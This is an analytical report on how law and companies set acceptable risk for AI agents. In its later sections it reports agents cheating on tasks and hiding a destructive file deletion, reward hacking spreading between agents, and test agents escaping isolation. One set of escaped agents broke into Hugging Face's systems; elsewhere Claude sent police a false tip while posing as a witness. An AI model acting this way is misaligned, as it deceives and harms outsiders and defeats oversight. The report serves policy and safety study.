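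Before it makes such a request, the Office can open a formal dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A series of these agreements could show what level of risk the Commission accepts, although each would bind only one company.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for AI models on 2 August 2026. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that these rules address AI acting outside human control. About three weeks after gaining this power, the Commission sent companies its first requests for information, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Uuk cited press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients.

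The Office needs enough skilled staff to challenge a company's technical argument. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit alone, with salaries high enough to attract leading specialists. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. An understaffed regulator can more easily check that a company has provided a justification than find a mistake in it.

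### Why agents fit badly

AI agents complicate both sets of rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, a fairly stable level of risk and a well-defined division of labour between the people responsible for it. An agent that chooses its own steps and can take on new tasks fits none of these assumptions well.

The first difficulty is that high-risk status depends on intended use. A letting agency might buy a general-purpose office agent and have it book boiler repairs. If the agent overlooked a carbon monoxide leak, a tenant could die, but booking repairs is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the agency then has the same agent sort applications for a job in its office, the strictest rules could apply because recruitment is on the list, although a mistake would only make someone miss an interview.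 The boiler error is also far too small to count as a systemic risk under the Act's rules for models. Neither of the Act's two main sets of safety rules may therefore cover a fatal mistake by an ordinary business agent.

Draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. This would make it harder for a provider to sell a general-purpose agent while disclaiming most of the responsibility for how it is used. The boiler bookings would still not be on the list of high-risk uses.

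The second difficulty is that one firm may train the model, another build the agent, and a third deploy it. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the model's developer usually has the most expertise and resources, while the other two know more about how people will use the agent. The model's developer cannot foresee every risk that comes from connecting the model to particular tools and accounts. The deployer knows what the model's developer learned in testing only if the developer shares it.

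The 2026 amendment deals with part of this problem. A firm that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documents, describe the system's known failures and give access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. In that case, the letting agency could have to judge, without the evidence it would need, whether the residual risk is acceptable.

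Test results from one setting are also a poor guide to performance in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A loss threshold based on the first office would have been little use in the second. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and consistent, which is easier to measure for a system that reads X-rays than for one that runs a shop and deals with customers who try to trick it.

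### What liability law adds

If regulators haven't set an acceptable level of risk, a court may have to decide after harm occurs whether a company took too much. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier to bring. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

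The main European law that remains is a revised directive on defective products, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive defines acceptable risk in words rather than numbers, and courts will have to work out what safety people are entitled to expect from an agent.

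The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data. It doesn't cover harm to businesses or purely financial losses, such as money an agent sends to the wrong account. Victims in those cases depend on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. The directive may also not cover damage an agent does while its developer is still testing it, because the developer has not yet put it on the market.

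Incidents of that kind revived the debate in the autumn of 2026. According to Uuk, several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, said that the incidents pointed to gaps in the law and that neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, maintained that the AI Act was sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. The two positions partly concern different things, since the Act can make a company reduce a risk, but a business whose systems an agent has damaged also wants to know who will pay.

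American courts decide many such claims under the law of negligence, which asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in 1947. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an agent creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that one of a company's customers dies, and a court values that loss at $10 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. On Hand's test, the company is negligent if it skips a check costing $8,000 but not if it skips one costing $15,000. Under the British rule, a company can skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The company would probably have to pay for both checks, since even the lowest factor suggested for risks to the public is about two. Courts do not always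 apply Hand's formula, and with a new kind of agent they would struggle to estimate the probability of harm.

### Three American state laws

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks and how it reduces those risks. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. California does not approve the thresholds or prohibit the release of a model that exceeds them.

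The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something on a specified list, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

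New York came closer to setting a limit. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amended law lowers the threshold to 50 people, so it covers smaller disasters, but it drops the prohibition on release.

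The most visible remaining difference between the two states is how quickly developers must report a critical safety incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that they will have 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. California's deadline shortens to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can discover that a company ignored its own framework or left out unfavourable results, but state law sets no numerical limit on risk that the auditor could use to judge whether the framework itself accepts too much.

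### The size of a catastrophe and its probability

A figure such as 50 deaths sets how severe an event must be before the law covers it, but does not limit how likely the event may be. Suppose one developer accepts a 1 in 100 chance each year that its models will cause a catastrophe as California defines it, and another accepts a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Both can use the same definition in their frameworks. Over ten years, the first developer runs a risk of almost 1 in 10 and the second a risk of 1 in 100,000.

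The word "material" in California's definition suggests that a remote possibility would not count, but the law sets no minimum probability. California officials could publish a figure, as American aviation officials did for "extremely improbable", though the law doesn't require one.

A definition based on single incidents also leaves out harm that builds up slowly. If agents in charge of household repairs overlooked gas leaks in 60 homes and one person died in each, the death toll would exceed California's figure of 50, but none of the deaths would qualify because each would be a separate incident. The definition suits the disasters that legislators had in mind, but a limit for everyday agents would need to be a rate, such as deaths per million repairs.

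### The White House accord and the leaked bill

The United States has no general federal law on acceptable AI risk, although the federal government can act against particular models, as its June order against Anthropic showed. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

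The companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. This matters little if the auditors wait for the standards before starting. But standards for internal controls might not specify how much risk is acceptable. A company may have an independent safety team, careful records and a clear procedure for approving releases, and still use them to approve a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

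A draft federal law that leaked in October would let the government block an AI model, but only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had circulated the draft in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

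The requirement to go to court would protect a developer from a sudden order like the one in June. But "imminent" is a condition about timing, so the government could fail to meet it for a model with a 1 in 50 chance of enabling a catastrophe over the next five years, even if no regulator would accept that risk.

The burden of proof matters even more when the evidence is poor, and with risks as uncertain as those of advanced AI, it can have more effect than the wording of the limit. Suppose experts cannot tell whether a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. If AI followed the American rule for aircraft, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, the developer could not release the model. Under the leaked bill, the government would have to prove the danger, so the model would stay on the market. The European rules are in between, because the company must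 justify its decision but can release the model without permission, and the Commission needs grounds to intervene.

### Should developers choose the level?

Developers know their models best because they have seen the failed tests, the behaviour of earlier versions and the ways customers use the models. Regulators learn most of this from developers. Developers can also change a test within days of finding that it is no longer adequate for a new model, whereas the amendment that postponed the EU's high-risk rules took about eight months from proposal to law.

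The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations covered only a handful of models when the Act passed. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its rules to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

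This is a good argument against writing test scores or computing power into law, but a much weaker one against a legal limit on harm itself. Britain's nuclear regulators still use bounds on the yearly risk of death that date from 1988, although reactors and methods of analysis have changed, because the value people place on staying alive has not become outdated.

The main argument against letting developers set the acceptable level of risk is that they profit from the risk. CSET warns that commercial interests may get in the way of caution. Suppose delaying a release would cost a developer $20 million and halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The delay would reduce the expected damage by $50 million, so it would be worthwhile for society. But if the developer has only $10 billion to pay damages, the delay would reduce its own expected payments by just $5 million. The developer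 would have a financial reason not to wait, even if it estimated every figure correctly and expected to pay all it could.

A company's knowledge of its model helps it estimate that 1 in 1,000 chance, but gives it no special authority to decide whether other people should have to live with it. Ziosi and colleagues note that aviation separates these two tasks by having the regulator set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, even though manufacturers know their aircraft better. An AI regulator that wanted to do the same would have to choose a figure without aviation's long accident record, and would then need enough experts to tell whether a developer's estimate was honest.

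## Business agents, where builders and deployers weigh different risks

Companies use AI agents to answer customers, repair IT faults, look up records and update accounts. European and American law leaves most decisions about acceptable risk to companies, so a product team at the developer and a manager at the deployer usually decide how often an ordinary business agent may fail. The product team wants an agent that businesses will buy and keep using. The manager has to deal with what the agent does to the firm's files, staff and customers.

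### What 35 developers worried about

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on reducing an agent's risks. Before the interview, each developer picked from a list of eight principles, such as privacy, reliability and fairness, the three that mattered most for the product. They then rated how relevant the risks under those three principles were. The researchers drew five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them.

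Each developer also drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk that the team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. If the risk is that an agent deletes the wrong file, one cause might be a vague instruction, and asking the user to confirm would help prevent the deletion. One consequence might be lost work, which a backup would limit.

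The developers' main concerns fell into ten groups:

| Risk | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate output | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| Breaking the rules set for the agent | 8 |
| Different behaviour in similar situations | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for the agent's actions | 8 |
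| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Unauthorised people gaining control of the agent | 3 |

These figures show how many people mentioned a risk, not how likely or serious it is. Only three developers raised unauthorised use, but one of them had found during testing that an attacker could take complete control of the computer running the agent.

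When the developers explained their rankings, 14 mentioned how well the agent did its task, 13 mentioned whether people would use it, and 12 mentioned failures after launch. Eleven considered legal compliance and nine considered business priorities. Lee and colleagues conclude that the developers put risks to a product's success before wider harms, such as the loss of jobs and users' privacy. They contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the main concerns about AI.

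The published rankings complicate the conclusion about privacy. Sixteen developers listed leaks of confidential information among their five risks, and 13 of them ranked this risk first. The category includes personal data and trade secrets. One developer prioritized it because clients always worry about sharing details such as ID numbers with outside tools. Commercial pressure can therefore protect privacy when the client cares about it.

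It is less likely to protect jobs, since replacing staff may be the reason a client buys the agent. But the rankings provide little evidence of how developers weigh that risk. Only three of the 35 developers chose the principle that covers effects on jobs, and the random draw put jobs on only one developer's list. That developer ranked them fourth out of five.

The study covers one company and relies on what developers said about their own work. These developers all had experience reducing agent risks, so they may be more alert to those risks than most. The three researchers who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, but they discussed the coding with colleagues outside the company. Lee and colleagues did not interview IBM's customers, who might have ranked the same risks differently.

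### Controls that make an agent less useful

Many of the developers' controls reduced risk by making the product less agentic. Fifteen developers restricted how freely it could adapt, for instance by fixing some of its steps or answers in advance. Eight limited its tools or how it could use them, seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier tasks. One team replaced a fixed search process with an agent to make the product more adaptable, then went back to a predefined workflow because the agent's results were hard to repeat.

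Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful, and 22 mentioned the engineering work that controls require. Developers do this work and may lose sales if the agent becomes less capable, but much of the benefit of the controls goes to deployers and their customers. So a developer may stop adding controls earlier than a cautious deployer would like.

Other controls don't restrict the agent's abilities. Fourteen developers checked its actions or output, often with a second AI model, and 13 showed users its sources or a record of its steps. But 17 developers worried that their controls behaved inconsistently, because many of the controls also ran on language models.

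For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in industries including telecoms, banking and aviation. One telecoms architect wanted one AI system to write a program and another to write the safeguards that check it, because a single system that misunderstood the task could repeat the misunderstanding in the check. The architect compared this to the old rule that developers should not be the only people testing their own software.

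### When 80% is good enough

One IBM developer set a minimum performance of 80% for an IT agent and said that an agent below that level would be "actively harming your system rather than helping". The developer wanted to stop errors from building up over a long task, so it matters whether the 80% applies to each step or to the whole task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of completing ten steps without an error. To complete 80% of ten-step tasks without an error, it would have to get about 97.8% of the steps right.

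A development lead at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines told Bosch and colleagues that getting eight answers out of ten right was not enough, because nobody could tell which two were wrong. The IBM developer's agent had an advantage because the team had designed its actions so that people could undo them. An 80% success rate may be tolerable if failures are obvious and easy to reverse, but a hidden error in a crew plan might go unnoticed until a flight is short of a pilot.

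In the same interviews, a software architect working on driver-assistance systems had a target of one failure in 100 million hours. The architect thought the industry did not yet have methods to show that such systems were trustworthy. A strict limit is of little use to a deployer if nobody can test whether the system meets it.

### What Singapore advises deployers to do

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance for organisations that use agents, whether they build or buy them. The government announced the first version in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The guidance adds to a set of guidelines that Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes as non-binding.

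IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out roughly these steps:

1. **Decide whether the task suits an agent.** The organisation weighs the benefits against the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity depends on matters such as access to sensitive data and whether people can undo the agent's actions. Likelihood depends on matters such as the agent's freedom to choose its own steps and its exposure to untrusted websites.
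2. **Limit what the agent can do.** The organisation restricts its tools and access, and gives it an identity so that staff can trace its actions.
3. **Make people responsible.** The organisation divides responsibilities among its own staff and outside vendors, and decides which actions need a person's approval. It also checks that reviewers are still paying attention, for example by tracking how often they overrule the agent.
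4. **Test and monitor.** Before launch, staff test whether the agent completes tasks correctly, follows policy and uses its tools properly. They then introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it.
5. **Prepare users.** People who work with the agent need to know what it can do, what data it can see and what they are responsible for.

These steps help an organisation find and reduce risks, but the organisation still has to decide how much risk to accept. IMDA's list of risk factors has no weights or cut-off score. One factor is how much error the organisation's field can tolerate, which is much of what a deployer has to work out. A bank and a marketing agency could follow the same steps with the same agent and reach opposite decisions.

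IMDA includes an example from Dayos, a Singapore company that used its own agent platform to replace its IT ticketing system. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets went into the lowest-risk tier, where the agent acts without an engineer. An employee reviews a sample of these every two weeks. Another 30% went into the middle tier, where an engineer must approve any repair. The remaining 10% includes security changes and updates to live systems.

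Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. It reasons that mistakes in the lowest tier, which includes password resets and access requests, can do no lasting damage because staff can reverse every action. But if an impostor persuaded the agent to reset an employee's password, the impostor could take information from the employee's files before staff changed the password back. In this tier, the person making the request also confirms the agent's proposal, so the confirmation step would not stop an impostor. A fortnightly review might not find the mistake until long after the theft.

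Dayos also developed and deployed the agent itself, so it could change the agent if a tier seemed too risky, and it would suffer much of the harm from a mistake. A company that buys an agent from a vendor may be able to limit what the agent can access but not to inspect or repair it. IMDA counts this lack of visibility and control as a separate risk factor.

### When agents meet other companies' agents

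A deployer has even less control when its agent deals with agents that belong to other organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examined this problem for the Australian government's industry department. They distinguish three kinds of setting:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation controls all the agents, as when an insurer runs several agents that process claims.
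- **Federated governance.** Several organisations use a shared system, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet on the public internet, where no central authority governs them.

Reid and colleagues advise a deployer to identify its setting, choose suitable controls, recognise which risks it cannot control alone, and decide for itself whether to deploy. They make no policy recommendations, but they point out risks that no existing body is in a position to manage.

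Suppose a retailer accepts one wrong order in 10,000 from its purchasing agent. The agent meets that limit, but the supplier's agent misreads one order in 100. Customers would then receive the wrong goods about 100 times as often as the limit allows. The retailer could not discover this by testing only its own agent. It needs an agreement with the supplier on the error rate for completed orders, or a way to check each order after the supplier's agent has read it.

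### What failure rate should a deployer refuse?

Public test results can help a deployer compare agents before buying one. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats when it takes a shortcut that appears to complete the job but defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

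Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Whether any of these rates is acceptable to a buyer depends on the job.

In a simple calculation with invented costs, an agent saves a company an amount *s* each time it does a job honestly, and each cheat costs the company an amount *c*. The agent is worth using, in purely financial terms, as long as its rate of cheating is below

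s / (s + c)

| Task | Saving per honest run | Cost of a cheat | Highest rate at which the agent still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising internal meetings | $10 | $5 to redo the summary | 66.7% |
| Clearing shared storage, with no check | $10 | $20,000 of lost work | 0.05% |
| Clearing shared storage, with a $2 check that catches 99% of cheats | $8 after the check | $20,000 if the check misses it | 3.8% |

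If the failure rates from the tests carried over to these tasks, even Gemini 3.8 Flash would be just good enough to summarise meetings, provided that staff noticed the bad summaries. It would save about 58 cents a run, and GPT-6.2 Astra would save $9.88. If the two models cost about the same, a company would have no reason to accept Flash's higher failure rate. But even Astra's rate would be 16 times too high for clearing storage without a check.

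With the $2 check, Astra would be good enough to clear storage, but the result for Claude Opus 5.5 would be unclear. Its measured rate is slightly above the 3.8% limit, but according to Faisal the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the true rate could easily be on either side of the limit. A cautious deployer would ask for more tests or a better check.

The average across scenarios can also hide a weakness that matters to a particular deployer. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. If the deployer's work resembled that scenario, 20% would be the more relevant figure. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a deployer can look for the one closest to its own work. The company pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

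An agent may also behave differently in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the record showed the cheat had been accepted. 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. These experiments gave agents an opportunity to cheat, so the percentages may not apply to everyday work. Deployers whose agents will share results still have good reason to test the whole team.

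Agents also go wrong in ways other than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. Only 6% involve reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating, while 43% involve "overeagerness" and 17% involve destructive actions. A report can belong to several categories. About 79% of the incidents caused negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% caused severe harm. An AI model labelled the reports, which nobody has verified, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. The figures therefore can't show how often agents cause severe harm, but they suggest that a count of failures would mix trivial ones with severe ones.

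The calculation for clearing storage also holds only if whoever chooses the agent counts the whole $20,000 loss. If a manager's own budget bears only $200 of it and another team bears the rest, the manager would break even at a cheating rate of 4.8%, about 95 times the break-even rate for the company as a whole. The same gap can arise between a vendor and its customer.

### Who pays for the errors that remain

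The IBM developers disagreed about who should answer for an agent's mistakes. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it performed badly. Another insisted on separating the agent's failures from the user's, because a company would not want to fire an employee for something the agent did. Fifteen developers felt they had limited responsibility for some risks, often because another team had built the component involved.

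A contract can settle who pays for a failure, but the vendor and customer may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, each paying $36,000 a year for an agent, and its contract limits its liability to one year's fees. If an agent wipes a customer's database and causes a $200,000 loss, the vendor pays at most $36,000, or 0.1% of its annual fees, and the customer bears the other $164,000. The vendor could therefore afford a failure rate that exposes each customer to a potentially ruinous loss.

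The vendor would have good reasons for the cap. It did not decide to connect the agent to a live database, and it may not know whether the customer kept backups. Its customers also use the same model, so a faulty update could harm all of them on the same day. Without a cap, the vendor could owe $200 million, more than five times its yearly revenue from the agent.

The customer could reply that only the vendor can test the update before releasing it. That argument is strong when the update caused the loss, but weak when the customer gave the agent access it did not need. A fairer contract could make the vendor pay more for losses from faulty updates and the customer pay for losses from careless permissions. The parties would need reliable records to tell the two apart, and 16 of the IBM developers worried about actions nobody could explain or trace. The vendor could also release each update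 to 20 customers first, which would limit the initial loss to $4 million if it spotted the fault before releasing the update more widely.

Insurance could cover some of the gap, but the shared model makes that insurance harder to price. Suppose each of the 1,000 customers has a 2% chance of a $200,000 loss each year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, or $4 million. If they all come from faulty updates that hit every customer at once, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $200 million in one year. The average cost is the same, but the insurer must hold far more in reserve.

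That would give the insurer reason to raise its premiums, limit its total payout or exclude failures of a shared model. Past claims would be a poor guide to pricing if developers had since replaced the models involved. An insurer could offer better terms to deployers that keep backups and require approval for deletions, since those precautions limit the damage even when the model is at fault. If the insurer excluded shared failures and the vendor capped its liability, the customer would bear most of the loss from an update it could neither test nor prevent.

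## Agents that acted on outsiders' systems during testing

AI agents can harm outsiders before anyone buys them, because developers first put them through demanding tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sending the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Unlike a company that chooses an agent and signs a contract to use it, neither Hugging Face nor the police had agreed to be part of a test.

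### How a test at OpenAI reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the classifiers that block such work in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". Agents had no direct internet access and could get software packages only through an internal service.

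That isolation had already failed by 26 May, when some agents had reached the internet, according to OpenAI's August technical report. An internal team noticed some of these cases around that time. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the hacking test, but those on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of the internal service. They took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

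Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems to try to get a passing score on the test, taking some internal data and downloading four private collections of code. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Some joined in despite recognising that it was outside their task.

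Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network led to a new investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

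OpenAI then blocked the test from running, shut down the research model behind most of the attack and isolated its test environments from the internet much more strictly. It also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. In June the test had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Staff are now expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

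OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but an attack that investigators have already studied is easier to detect than a new one.

### Hugging Face's account and OpenAI's reply

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company reported it to law enforcement, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

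Hugging Face's investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, so the investigators used a Chinese model they could run on their own machines. Commercial safeguards had therefore hindered the company's defence against agents whose safeguards OpenAI had removed for a test. Hugging Face did not name the providers that had blocked it, and said it was not arguing against such safeguards.

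OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation but added that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with a short update from OpenAI. OpenAI published its full report a month later.

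Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, studied the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could redact confidential material, although the investigators say they noted any redaction important to their conclusions. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI to explain why its staff let the test continue in June.

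### What Claude did on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour, including running commands on someone else's server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

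Philadelphia police received a false homicide tip on 18 July, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that Claude had posed as someone with knowledge of an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

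In another case, Claude sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that practice versions of the site had failed to load. Anthropic had apparently assumed that they would load, or that Claude would stop if they didn't. Claude sent the applications in May and August, so by August Anthropic had either not noticed the first ones or not fixed the cause.

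Anthropic had made a different mistake in four more serious incidents that it disclosed in July and September. Claude gained access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, but someone had configured the tests wrongly and the connection was live. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 test records found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which had happened in January. Anthropic found that one in August, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

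After the July disclosures, Anthropic built a classifier to detect agents that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that in October the company removed web access from all its internal tests.

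### "Minimal" and "unacceptable"

Anthropic wrote that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). These verdicts are compatible, because Anthropic was judging how much harm the tip did and the police how Anthropic had treated them.

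If a gas engineer goes to the wrong flat and leaves a valve open, an open window may prevent any damage, but the tenant would still expect a call the same day.

The harm was also small partly by luck, because a police spam filter stopped the tip. Suppose one such tip in ten gets through and each of those wastes 40 hours of detectives' time. False tips then waste an average of four hours each, even though most waste none. An innocent person named in a tip could suffer much greater harm. The actual harm from one tip is therefore weak evidence of whether the risk was acceptable when the test began.

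The two measures rank the incidents in opposite orders:

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Break-in to live systems; private code and data taken | One false tip, caught by a spam filter |
| Who discovered it first | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| Time until the developer told those affected | 9 days from the start of the break-in | 81 days |
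| Developer's first public account | 21 July | 9 October |

OpenAI's agents did far more damage, but Anthropic took nine times as long to tell the people affected. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and could confirm the connection, which helped OpenAI.

A single limit on harm would not have covered the police's complaint. Developers would also need a limit on how long they can take to detect an incident and tell those affected. The deadlines in American state laws apply to critical safety incidents, which are unlikely to include a tip in a spam folder. After the October report, a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately and called this "not optional", according to Cross. But a company can only report incidents it has noticed, so a duty to report does little unless the company must also look for them.

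The same problem affects the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems. OpenAI could have stopped its test at any time, but it did not do so before the break-in because its staff had not understood what the agents were doing.

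### Who could have consented?

Companies often hire people to attack their own systems. The contract normally specifies which systems the testers may touch and when, and whom to call if something breaks. Hugging Face could have agreed to a test like that. OpenAI did not ask because it expected its agents to stay inside the test environment, where they would have posed no risk to outsiders.

Developers can no longer rely on that assumption. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that AI companies cannot guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments. A developer running a hacking test now knows that it may put outsiders at risk, even if it cannot say which ones.

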